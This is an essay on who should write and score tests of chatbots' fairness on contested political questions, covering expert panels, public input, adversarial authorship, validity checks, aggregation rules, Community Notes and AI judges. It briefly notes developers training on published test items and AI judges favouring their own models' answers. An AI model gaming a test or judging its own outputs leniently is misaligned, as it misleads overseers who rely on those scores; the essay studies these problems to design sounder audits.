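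The failure on incentives is serious. When companies and outside testers both have the wrong incentives, Thurnherr and colleagues would give publicly accountable government bodies a bigger role. That makes sense for biological weapons, which neither political party wants people to build. It makes less sense for abortion, because the government of the day usually belongs to one side.

Verifiability matters just as much, because it is a safeguard when a test author's interests differ from the public's. It depends on whether a public body could detect that a test didn't work, and how long that would take. If a company writes an easy test of whether its model helps novices with dangerous biology, someone can eventually compare the result with what novices manage in a laboratory. There is no comparable way to check a test of fairness on abortion.

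None of the eight criteria covers who had a say in the test. This matters little in a test for pathogens, but the legitimacy of a values test depends heavily on it.

### Developers, agencies and academics

A developer can write the tests itself, as Anthropic did with its paired prompts. It can claim to know its model best, and it can write tests quickly and cheaply. The typical failure is a conflict of interest, which can skew the company's choices even if nobody acts in bad faith.

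A public agency can claim a mandate from voters, and it may be able to handle classified material and get access that companies refuse to others. In 2025, the government AI institutes of Singapore and the United Kingdom led a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Thurnherr and colleagues note that tests developed inside an agency use a lot of public resources and do little to build up independent testers. On political questions, the typical failure is that a new government changes the test. In Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Andrew Hall would let government set ground rules but not judge particular answers. He thinks letting it judge answers would lead to the state control of information that the First Amendment is meant to prevent.

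Academics are trained in measurement and usually publish their methods. Hall's study of perceived slant with Westwood and Grimmer is one example of their work. The main drawback is delay, since a developer may replace a model before a journal has reviewed the paper about it. Hall has responded by founding Free Systems, a lab that publishes its results on Substack, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*. Publishing faster means fewer people check the work beforehand.

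When academics write the tests, the typical problem is that they think alike and share an ideological bias. Academics also have outside ties. Hall, for example, advises Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of political answers. He discloses this, and it isn't improper, but choosing academics over a company may not bring in different people.

### Forum AI's expert panel

Forum AI has built its method around who does the judging. Campbell Brown, a former television anchor and head of news at Meta, founded it with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety there. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that Forum AI had a network of more than 500 experts. The best known included Larry Summers, a Democratic former Treasury Secretary, Kevin McCarthy, a Republican former House Speaker, and the historian Niall Ferguson.

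Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* gives four principles for selecting them:

1. Experts must be able to reason dispassionately about contested issues. They may be partisan, but they have to understand the competing schools of thought and present each one fairly.
2. Experts must have prominent public reputations. None of them rates answers anonymously.
3. Together, the experts should reason better than current AI systems on the hardest questions, because they know which sources to trust and which uncertainties matter.
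4. The panel should include different kinds of expert as well as different viewpoints. On a disputed military strike, a former policymaker might interpret the official signals, a journalist might pick out the first-hand reporting, and an academic might supply the history.

The fourth principle is probably the most useful, since a panel of economists from both parties can still miss something a reporter would notice. The third is the least secure basis for authority, because the panel's lead over AI may not last, and even a model that reasoned better than every panellist would have no special standing to decide how to weigh a fetus's life against a woman's freedom.

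Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the panel's judgment becomes a test. The company first collects topics and questions from online data. It then interviews experts at length about what makes a good answer and turns their reasoning into scoring criteria. The experts try these on real chatbot answers, and the company revises the criteria until different experts reach consistent verdicts. Finally, it calibrates AI judges to apply the criteria at scale and sends the hardest cases to a bipartisan panel and its own leadership. So the experts shape the scoring rules, but the company chooses the questions and helps decide the hardest cases.

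Revising a criterion until experts agree could remove the most revealing part of the test. Experts often disagree about a factual item because its wording is vague, and a better criterion fixes that, but their disagreement about abortion may reflect the real dispute. Forum AI accepts that some disagreements can't be eliminated and says that its judges capture the "central tendency" of expert opinion.

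The company also treats its experts' reputations as a safeguard. They have spent decades building their public standing, so the company considers them much less likely than anonymous raters to give in to pressure or "quiet capture". This is plausible for flagrant misconduct, since a former Secretary of State who took money to approve an obviously slanted answer would risk a great deal.

But reputation deters people only from mistakes that others can recognise, and without an answer key an expert can defend almost any verdict. Reputation also depends on the audience. A politician's comes largely from their own party, so protecting it may mean never conceding a point to the other side. And because AI judges produce most of the scores, a panellist can disown an embarrassing one.

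Experts can also lose their reputations for reasons unrelated to the audit. Three weeks after the launch, Summers said he would step back from public commitments following the release of emails that showed his continued contact with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025). This isn't evidence about the quality of Forum AI's work, but when an auditor relies on famous people, critics have an easy reason to dismiss its findings if one of them is disgraced.

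Forum AI wants members of both parties but rejects a strict headcount, arguing that a "perfectly balanced nose count" can drive out independent thinkers. This concern is reasonable, because a quota tends to select people for their loyalty, and two loyalists with opposite views may write worse questions than one thoughtful person from either side. But outsiders can't check whether someone is dispassionate, and people are likely to see dispassion more readily in those who share their assumptions. Since anyone can verify a headcount, even though it is a crude measure, Forum AI could publish the political balance of the experts behind each test without making it a quota.

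Brown and Goldfarb chose the panel themselves. They write in Forum AI's founding statement that they "assembled" the network, and they describe no role for outsiders in nominating or rejecting members.

The money comes from investors and from customers who pay a monthly fee. Axios reported a $3 million seed round that included the venture fund of Perplexity, an AI company. Some experts are paid and others own shares. HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a speaker page for a 2026 conference, describes the customers as AI labs, enterprises and government contractors.

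Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* calls for "independent assessors with no financial stake in the outcome", but the company falls short of that ideal. It has a stake in keeping AI labs as customers, which could make it lenient. It also offers data for training models to handle delicate questions, and its experts write content to fill the gaps its evaluations find, which could make it severe. Its harsh results for chatbots' election answers don't suggest leniency, but nobody outside the company can say how much either incentive matters.

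### Public samples, opposing camps and affected groups

Forum AI argues that the median rater can't judge whether an answer about Iranian nuclear negotiations gives the strongest version of each side's case. Others have asked the public anyway, on the grounds that ordinary people have to live with the answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) gathered principles from a representative sample of US adults and used them to train a language model. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and changed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in some of the places where respondents disagreed with it.

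In another exercise, OpenAI came close to letting the public write a test. Participants rated six possible scoring criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. But OpenAI supplied the prompts, and participants never saw one another's criteria, so they couldn't support or improve them.

A citizens' assembly lets people hear each other before they decide. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that organisers typically invite a random sample of the population and then draw members by lottery from those who accept. Members of a 2024 German assembly on disinformation also worked with input from thousands of people online. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom in 2023. A demographically representative sample discussed nine potentially divisive policy questions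 in three weekly one-hour sessions, and an AI system drafted statements of their common ground. The researchers chose the nine questions from about 5,500, using earlier participants' ratings of which topics mattered. They left out the expert testimony that a full assembly would hear. An assembly writing a test about abortion would need that testimony and far more than three hours.

Public input is expensive, and it can also be unreliable. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who decline. Teams that OpenAI funded to experiment with public input found that opinions changed frequently, even from one day to the next, and that unequal access to technology could skew the results. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when language models summarise a discussion, they tend to under-represent minority positions.

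Advocates from opposing camps are less representative of the public but much better at spotting a loaded question. Some scientists use a similar approach called adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together, often with an arbiter. In 2001, for instance, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman agreed on experiments to test their competing claims about human reasoning, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter.

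For a test on abortion, a pro-life group and a pro-choice group could each draft prompts and object to the other's. If they couldn't agree on whether to say "fetus" or "unborn child", they could include both versions and see whether the chatbot's answer changed. Each side would then find it hard to dismiss the result as its opponents' work. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) makes opposing camps the judges. He asks whether large and equal shares of each side would say that an answer fairly includes their perspective. He also has a project to build neutrality tests.

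Joint authorship is slow, and like a commission with equal numbers from each party, it can end in deadlock or collusion. The two groups may also agree to ignore people who belong to neither, such as someone who opposes abortion but doesn't want the state to ban it.

People directly affected by a system may know about failures that experts and party activists would miss. The Collective Intelligence Project has built Weval, a free platform where doctors, teachers and community groups can write their own tests. According to the project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*, existing tests cover subjects such as mental health safety and regional legal reasoning. For hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends that job candidates and disability experts be able to challenge a test's requirements, labels and metrics, and that each version come with a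 record of whose values it represents.

That record would be useful for any values test, because affected groups rarely have one opinion or one representative. For example, what a chatbot says about abortion affects both women who regret having one and women who are grateful they did. An auditor who invites a single organisation to speak for "women" has already chosen a side. Consulting more groups reduces this risk but costs more, and volunteers may be unable to keep their tests up to date.

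### Who chooses the choosers

Whether experts or the public should write the tests depends partly on the task. A diplomat can judge better than most voters whether a chatbot has left out an important argument about Iran's nuclear programme. But whether preventing an Iranian bomb is worth the risk of war depends on values, on which the diplomat has no special authority. People who have studied a trade-off for years do understand it better, and a good test should use what they know about the consequences. But experts also tend to differ from the public in education and income, and perhaps in what they are prepared to sacrifice, so agreement among them is weak evidence of fairness.

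A representative sample reproduces the population's majorities, which is a problem for small minorities. About one person in 200 in England and Wales is Jewish, so a randomly drawn assembly of 100 would have about a 60% chance of including no Jewish members. Reserving seats would help, but the minority could still lose every vote.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that citizens with incompatible religious and moral beliefs could share political principles through an overlapping consensus, in which each group accepts the same principles for its own reasons. For example, a Catholic might want a chatbot to state opponents' arguments accurately because lying is a sin, while an atheist might want the same because voters need good information. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, which lasts only while neither side can win, and it doesn't let a majority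 impose its view.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that the task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the one true morality. Besides overlapping consensus, he considered Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and social choice, which combines people's views through procedures such as voting.

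For an audit, overlapping consensus works best on rules of conduct. Both sides of the abortion debate could agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent statistics, or write for one side but refuse to write for the other. The veil of ignorance suggests checking whether each prompt's author would still accept it without knowing which side they were on. Neither idea settles whether the law should allow abortion at fifteen weeks, but a test doesn't need to settle that. A bigger problem is that Rawls looked for consensus only among "reasonable" views, so someone has to decide which views qualify.

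Gabriel's principles are meant to suit people all over the world, but most test authors represent one country at best. A sample of 1,000 people split equally among the United Nations' 193 members would include about five from each. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also shows that people can take part in testing without controlling it. It distinguishes framework authority, the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it, from content authority, the power only to add tasks, data or languages to a framework others designed. In the 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models.

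The same could easily happen with values. Kenyans might translate an American abortion test into Kiswahili and add local examples, while the scoring rules were still based on two sides modelled on Democrats and Republicans. It seems right for people from a country to write the questions about its laws. For a chatbot with users in many countries, test authors from each should at least be able to change the framework.

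Whoever writes the tests, we can ask where their authority comes from. If Forum AI's panel has authority because its founders chose it well, we can ask what gave the founders the right to choose. If a minister had appointed them, we could ask the same about the minister. The questions either go on forever or stop at someone whose authority people simply accept.

Anthropic recently sought feedback on its election safeguards from three outside groups. Lucas (2026) then attacked the choice in *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, an article for the conservative outlet The Daily Signal. Lucas reported that left-leaning organisations had given the groups significant funding, although one is a centre-right think tank and another, at Vanderbilt University, has also received grants from centre-right organisations. Consulting outsiders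 had moved the argument from Anthropic's own bias to the bias of the groups it picked.

A lottery means nobody selects the individual members, but it doesn't end the regress, because someone still decides which population to draw from, what to ask, and who briefs the members. An elected legislature can claim to speak for voters, but its majority is usually a party to the dispute. Commercial arbitration has a more modest solution, in which each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third, so neither side has to trust the other's nominee. This works less well when there are several sides, or when nobody agrees who may speak for one of them.

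Another reply is that test writers' authority depends on what happens after they are appointed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) aims to make authority answerable without expecting everyone to agree. People who object should get reasons and a response to their substantial points, and a successful challenge should change the rules. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) similarly calls for regulators to provide venues where diverse stakeholders can deliberate and contest decisions. This seems to be the best answer to the regress, although someone must also choose the people who hear the challenges. Critics could still dispute the choice of author, but they could also challenge the rules, which is more useful than attacking the author's associates.

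Who writes the original test still matters. An opponent of abortion who can appeal against one prompt at a time is worse off than one who helped write the whole test, so the right to object works best as an addition to mixed authorship.

### Matching the author to the question

These arguments suggest a procedure that gives different parts of a test to different authors:

1. Split the question into facts, definitions and value judgments.
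2. Give the factual items to subject experts, chosen for their record and without party quotas. Ask a second group to check their answer key.
3. For value judgments that concern everyone, have advocates from the main opposing camps write the items together. Then ask a representative sample which positions they left out.
4. Where the result depends on a disputed definition, include the people it is meant to protect and the people whose speech or conduct it could condemn.
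5. Let developers and agencies supply access, money and technical help, but not the standard of fairness. Publish who chose each author and how outsiders can challenge an item.

Vaccine safety is mostly a factual question. Large studies in several countries have found no link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism, so epidemiologists should write the answer key. A panel with equal numbers of believers and sceptics would make a settled finding look open. The key should rest on the published evidence rather than on one agency's position. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim that vaccines do not cause autism is not evidence-based, and the answer key for a test based on that page would have changed too. Parents who believe a vaccine injured their child can help write realistic prompts and may notice when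 a chatbot is accurate but contemptuous. Whether the state should make vaccination compulsory is a value judgment, so advocates on opposing sides should write that part of the test.

On immigration levels, economists can write items about wages and public finances, with a range of acceptable answers where studies disagree. They can't say how many people a country should admit, so advocates of lower and higher immigration should write the items on that question together. A representative sample of the public should then review the draft, because the two camps can leave out a lot, such as the views of people who want more skilled workers but fewer refugees. The national public has a strong claim to a say in the test because the policy is for its country, but would-be immigrants have a great deal at stake and no vote. They should be able to add items and challenge wording, although giving them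 a veto would settle part of the dispute over whose interests count.

The definition of antisemitism is the hardest of the three, because the choice changes the score. The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's 2016 working definition includes, among its possible examples of antisemitism, holding Israel to a standard not expected of other democracies. The Jerusalem Declaration, which a group of scholars published in 2021, says that criticism reflecting a double standard is not antisemitic in itself. Jewish organisations and scholars disagree about which definition is better, so an auditor can't settle the matter by consulting them. Supporters of each definition should write the test together, along with Palestinians and others whose criticism of Israel the test might label antisemitic.

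The test writers could start with the cases on which both definitions of antisemitism agree. Both count Holocaust denial as antisemitic, as well as holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does. The writers can agree on an answer key for those items, even though their reasons may differ. For criticism of Israel that only one definition would condemn, they should check whether the chatbot explains the disagreement accurately, and publish separate scores under each definition.

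## Writing and scoring tests across political divides

Suppose a pro-life group and a pro-choice group agree to write a test of how chatbots handle abortion, and an auditor will run it. Neither group trusts the other, so they need a procedure that lets each protect itself. Most of the steps below come from existing tests of chatbots, and the mutual veto comes from adversarial collaboration.

1. Sort the items into consensus and contested. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, do this before judging any answers. Where law, science or a shared moral norm settles an issue, their reviewers check that the answer keeps to the accepted position. Where nothing settles it, they look for missing perspectives and one-sided persuasion. For value questions, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, offer a simple cut-off: a question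 is contested if no answer attracts more than 70% of the raters. But this only works with balanced raters. If 94% of left-wing raters and 10% of right-wing raters accept a statement, a panel with three left-wing members for every right-wing one shows 73% agreement, and the statement passes as consensus. Equal panels show 52%.

2. Draft mirrored pairs of prompts for the contested items, in several wordings. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write texts for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral text fell between the model's own two extremes. About 88% of the variation arose within a single model, language and topic, mostly because the prompts had different wordings. A test with one prompt per topic would therefore tell us more about the prompt than about the model.

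3. Let each camp veto or rewrite the other's wording. The pro-life group might strike out "forced birth" and the pro-choice group "baby-killing". Real users do type such phrases, so the groups could keep them in matched pairs of loaded prompts and ban them only from the neutral ones. The veto needs limits, because otherwise a camp could delete every topic on which its favourite chatbot does badly. It could cover wording but not topics, and anyone who used it would have to propose a replacement. The auditor should publish the items on which the groups never agreed.

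4. Register the scoring plan before anyone runs a model. Mirrored pairs don't come with a scoring rule. Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, use about 115,000 pairs from Wikipedia's sections on controversies, and a model scores well if it holds the same view whichever side the prompt favours. Anthropic's test rewards a model for arguing both sides equally well. A chatbot that wrote two equally passionate abortion essays would do very well on Anthropic's test and very badly on VAL-Bench, so an auditor who picked the rule after reading the answers could pick the winner. The plan should also fix the model versions, the number of runs, the treatment of refusals, and how to combine the raters' scores.

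5. Hold some items back. Outsiders need to see most of the test in order to criticise it, but developers can train on anything the auditor publishes. The auditor could keep a random third secret, with both camps approving those items, and release them when it replaces them. If a model did much better on the public items than on the secret ones, its developer has probably trained for the test.

6. Score blind, as the Stanford study of perceived slant did by hiding the models' names. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, goes further. Its main AI judge came from a developer whose models were not in the study, a second judge rescored every pair of answers, and two people rated 50 pairs without seeing either judge's scores. The researchers also masked the countries' names, which changed the scores only slightly. An abortion test can't hide which side an essay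 is on, but it can hide the model and vary the order of the two essays.

7. Publish the results by rater group. A single score of 65 could mean that both camps were lukewarm, or that one was delighted and the other furious.

### Checking a test that has no answer key

Even if both camps follow every step, the test may not measure fairness. Economists have spent decades on a similar problem with stated-preference surveys, which ask people what they would pay for things that nobody sells, such as a cleaner river. There is no market price to compare with the answers. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies the economists' checks to language models.

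Content validity is whether a test's items cover what the test is meant to measure. If every item in the abortion test were about a fifteen-week limit, and none about public funding or doctors who refuse to take part, the test would measure fairness on only one law. Both camps can check this by reading the items. A language model may also have been trained on the test and be recalling it, which is another reason to hold items back.

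Construct validity has two parts. For the theoretical part, researchers predict what should and should not change the answers, then test those predictions. Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality and told each to advise a household on whether to vote for a clean-up, at annual costs from $20 to $3,000. A sensible adviser should recommend a yes vote less often as the cost rises. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. At that price, Claude Sonnet 5 never recommended it, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. Alexander and Kling recorded their predictions about income and region before running the second round, to avoid fitting them to the results.

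For an abortion test, an auditor might predict that replacing "fetus" with "unborn child" in both prompts of a pair will barely affect the even-handedness score. The auditor might also predict that the score will fall when a model is instructed to favour one side, and fall further when the instruction is stronger. Gupta and colleagues checked their AI judge in a similar way, using artificial answers whose correct scores they knew. Contradictory pairs of answers should have scored 0 but got 8. Pairs that agreed should have scored 100 but got 82, although human raters gave a sample of them 99. The judge could clearly tell the two kinds of pair apart, but its scores understated how much they differed.

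The other part of construct validity is convergent validity, which requires different ways of measuring the same thing to agree. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire on 75 policy questions and asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but this did not predict their votes. Two of the nine voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals, which looks more like caution than ideology. An auditor using only the questionnaire would have reported a political lean with some confidence. In the abortion case, the auditor could check whether the paired essays rank the models in roughly the same order as ordinary questions scored for perceived slant.

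Criterion validity compares the answers with a more accurate measure of the same thing. Economists can sometimes compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay. Alexander and Kling could not run this check, because a model never pays, but they suggest testing whether what a model says matches what it does. For instance, a school might ask a model to organise a debate on abortion. If the model writes equally good essays for both sides but invites three strong speakers for one side and a weak one for the other, its essay score is a poor guide to how it acts.

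As Alexander and Kling stress, passing all these checks shows that a model's answers are coherent, but coherent answers can still be wrong. The two newest models in their study passed every theoretical check that could be scored, yet one valued clean water at about four times the average for human respondents and the other at about six times. Similarly, an abortion test could pass every check while using a definition of fairness that half the country rejects. The checks are better at exposing bad tests, and an auditor can run most of them before asking either camp to accept a result.

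### Combining the scores of two panels

Suppose an auditor wants to rank three models by their fairness on abortion, and a left-wing panel and a right-wing panel have each rated all three from 0 to 100.

| Model | Left panel | Right panel | Average, equal panels | Average, 70% left raters | Less satisfied panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 66 | 68 | 68.8 | 66 |
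| C | 60 | 62 | 61 | 60.6 | 60 |

With equal panels, B has the highest average. A overtakes B once left-wing raters make up about 57% of the total, and at 70% A wins comfortably, even though no rater has changed their mind. If the auditor instead uses the lower of the two panel scores for each, B wins again and A comes last.

Averaging equal panels treats the two camps as deserving the same weight, however many people belong to each. It also treats extra approval on one side as making up for lost approval on the other. A therefore finishes ahead of C, even though the right-wing panel strongly dislikes A and both panels find C tolerable.

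Averaging over all raters assumes that the share of raters on each political side is meaningful. If 70% of raters are on the left because 70% of the country is, the average is a form of majority rule, which some people will find perfectly fair. But the 70% could also be an accident of who signed up.

When a model is scored by its less satisfied panel, no amount of enthusiasm in one camp can compensate for dissatisfaction in the other. This is a simple bridging score, high only when raters who usually disagree both approve. It also depends on the demanding assumption that a 60 from the left means the same as a 60 from the right. If the left-wing raters marked more harshly, giving every model 25 points less, the order under both averages would stay the same. But under the less-satisfied rule A would score 40 and C 35, so C would drop to last.

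The rules also differ in how easily raters can manipulate them. Left-wing raters could make A win under the equal-panel average by giving B 63 instead of 70, which nobody would notice. Under the less-satisfied rule, they would have to mark both B and C below 40. But a camp that wanted every chatbot to fail could give them all zero, and under this rule zero would be the final score.

The less-satisfied rule seems the best of the three for deciding whether a chatbot is acceptable to both sides, and it is similar to Stray's definition of neutrality. The choice is less obvious when ranking models, so the auditor should publish both panels' scores and let readers apply another rule if they prefer.

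### How Community Notes finds agreement

All these rules need to know which camp each rater belongs to. The social media platform X works this out from people's ratings. Its Community Notes system lets users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until 28 February 2022 a simple majority decided which notes appeared, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Since then X has used a bridging algorithm, which predicts each rating with this formula:

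predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater factor × note factor)

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms that make up a predicted rating. The overall mean is the average helpfulness rating. The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The two factors represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm learns from the pattern of ratings without asking anyone about their politics. The product of the factors raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The note term captures how helpful people find the note beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint can explain.

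In an invented example, the overall mean is 0.3, and two raters of average leniency have factors of +0.6 and −0.6. A partisan note has a note term of 0.1 and a factor of +0.6. The formula predicts 0.76 from the first rater and 0.04 from the second. Another note has a note term of 0.4 and a factor of +0.1, so the predictions are 0.76 and 0.64. The first rater likes both notes equally, but only the second note appeals to both raters.

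The algorithm searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on the note term is five times the penalty on the factors, so support that shared viewpoint can explain raises the note term only a little. A note appears publicly only if its note term is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and +0.5, and it passes some further checks (Laprevotte, 2026, *Needs More Ratings*).

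Few proposed notes are published. Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of them, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most of the post's viewers have already seen it. Meta, which has adopted X's algorithm, publishes about 6%. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that between 2021 and early 2025, 13.55% of the posts with at least one proposed note received a helpful one.

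Many notes go unpublished because they have too few ratings, rather than because the two sides disagree. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty works like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note with nine ratings therefore needs average support of about 0.80, after allowing for leniency and viewpoint, while a note with 90 ratings needs only 0.44. Of roughly 530,000 waiting notes that met every other core condition, a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had, but often those ratings never come. Since late 2025 X has also used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes X has already published. On past data, this rule reproduced three-quarters of X's decisions to publish and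 added about 36,000 notes, but it published the notes that both systems accepted a median of only 0.9 hours sooner.

Raters can also stop agreeing on a note once it is public. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 43,782 notes that X had displayed and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. Publication made the ratings more partisan, as people rated a note up or down according to whether they usually agreed with its author.

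Organised groups can exploit the system in both directions. Selvam and colleagues found that accounts pretending to disagree could create false consensus. Fewer than ten such ratings would have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added defences. The analysis covered only the core formula, without X's other protections, so the real figure may well be lower.

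Suppressing a good note looks easier. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, 5% to 20% of raters could block helpful notes they targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down good notes, even without coordinating, the filter meant to remove those raters stopped working and no helpful notes appeared. Columbia Journalism Review describes a real attempt. A Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers urged them to vote down a note correcting one of its owner's posts. The note had reached helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and another.

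The formula also gives each person a single factor, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second dimension, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused little disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may just have been worse, but the finding matters for anyone recruiting panels by party. On vaccines, a Republican and a Democrat who both trust public health agencies may agree with each other more than with sceptics in their own parties, and a panel with equal numbers from each party could contain no sceptics.

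An auditor can avoid several of these problems. X lets people choose which notes to rate, but an auditor can assign answers to raters at random and collect the same number of ratings for each. That removes the shortage of ratings and makes it much harder for people organizing on a Telegram channel to dominate the results. The auditor can also finish scoring before publishing anything. A new panel has no rating history, so the auditor would have to estimate people's viewpoints from a round of practice items, or ask them about their politics and use the less satisfied panel's score. Neither kind of bridging score measures whether an answer is true, so the factual items still need their answer key.

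### How far to trust AI judges

Human panels are too slow and expensive to grade everything, so most testers use an AI judge. Amayuelas and colleagues, for example, used one to score 12,318 pairs of answers. Such a judge could be politically biased, favour its own answers or misread the instructions.

The evidence of political lean comes mainly from models that developers have since replaced. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges from 2025 (Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which its researchers had picked as the rightmost, leftmost and a fairly central model in their early experiments. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the judges gave a clearly left-wing answer 50.1 on average, a clearly right-wing answer −62.3 and a balanced answer 15.5. This suggests that the judges misplaced the centre, although there was only one balanced answer and it may have leaned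 slightly left. The three judges agreed closely, so choosing them from across the spectrum had not removed the error. Radharapu and colleagues found in 2025 that models that stayed neutral when answering disputed questions often took sides when judging other answers to those questions.

More recently, *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to judge political stances. Their agreement was 0.91 for one kind of prompt and 0.82 for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek disagreed most often, but on one model's answers its average verdict differed only slightly from the majority's, by at most 0.04 on any topic. These results are reassuring, but they can't reveal a lean that all three judges share.

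Whether judges favour their own answers is more disputed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reran four well-known earlier studies and concluded that a judge's uncertainty explained, on average, 89.6% of the apparent favouritism. A judge that is unsure which of two answers is better will sometimes pick its own by chance, and the earlier studies had counted this as bias. Half of their reported results lost statistical significance after correcting for this.

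Models seem to differ in how much they favor their own political answers when acting as judges. When Amayuelas and colleagues compared three judges, Cohere's Command A rated its own pairs as even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two did, while the gap for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini was within half a point. The simplest protection is to keep a judge from scoring its own developer's models, as *Poli-Bias* did. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), by contrast, both judges were also among the six systems tested, and each could exclude an answer from the analysis by disagreeing with the other.

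Misreading the instructions may matter more than favouritism. In the three-judge comparison, Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and GPT rated 97.2% even-handed. The researchers examined 12 cases in which Gemini flagged unequal treatment and GPT did not, and they agreed with Gemini in 11. GPT had passed pairs in which both answers were long but one dodged the request or rebutted the arguments it was asked to make. Anthropic had seen GPT-5 do much the same with Llama 4's answers a year earlier. Command A seems to have reversed the refusal scale, since its scores fell when the other judges' scores rose.

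So a percentage from one AI judge means little. In Vetto's *Election Neutrality Bench*, a software vendor's test of long political conversations, four judges ranked the models in the same order. But Grok 4.3 passed 80% of the checks according to the most lenient judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 62% according to the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 70%, the choice of judge would have decided whether Grok 4.3 passed. The ranking can also change with the judge. *DOCKET* (2026), which compares AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with real ones, found that changing the judge preserved the differences between interest groups but not the ranking of models, and it sensibly does not interpret the ranking.

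How closely AI judges agree with people depends on the task. For *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three AI judges marked the stance of the same 200 texts. The average correlation was 0.77 among the people and 0.79 among the judges, so the judges were about as consistent as people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared a panel of three AI judges with three human volunteers on how far answers leaned left or right. The correlation was only 0.63, on the kind of answer that the judges had found hardest. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, people and models rated how well a summary represented someone's opinion, and the correlation never exceeded 0.4. This task is probably the closest of the three to asking whether a pro-life reader would recognise their own view in an essay.

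The first two of these studies had three human raters each, too few to show whether a judge agrees equally well with people on the left and on the right. Pooling the raters can hide a large difference between the two groups. Suppose an AI judge gave models A, B and C in the table above 88, 72 and 61. Its scores would be within two points of the left-wing panel's on every model, but 48 points away from the right-wing panel's on A. If the auditor checked the judge against a group with 70% left-wing raters, it would rank the models in the same order as the humans and would appear to pass.

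An auditor should therefore have both panels score a random sample of the answers and compare the judge's scores with each panel's. If the judge predicts both panels' scores well, it can grade the remaining answers. If it predicts only one panel's scores well, the auditor could tune a second judge to predict the other panel's and report the two judges' scores side by side, or have people grade those topics.

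## How paying and choosing the auditor changes the findings

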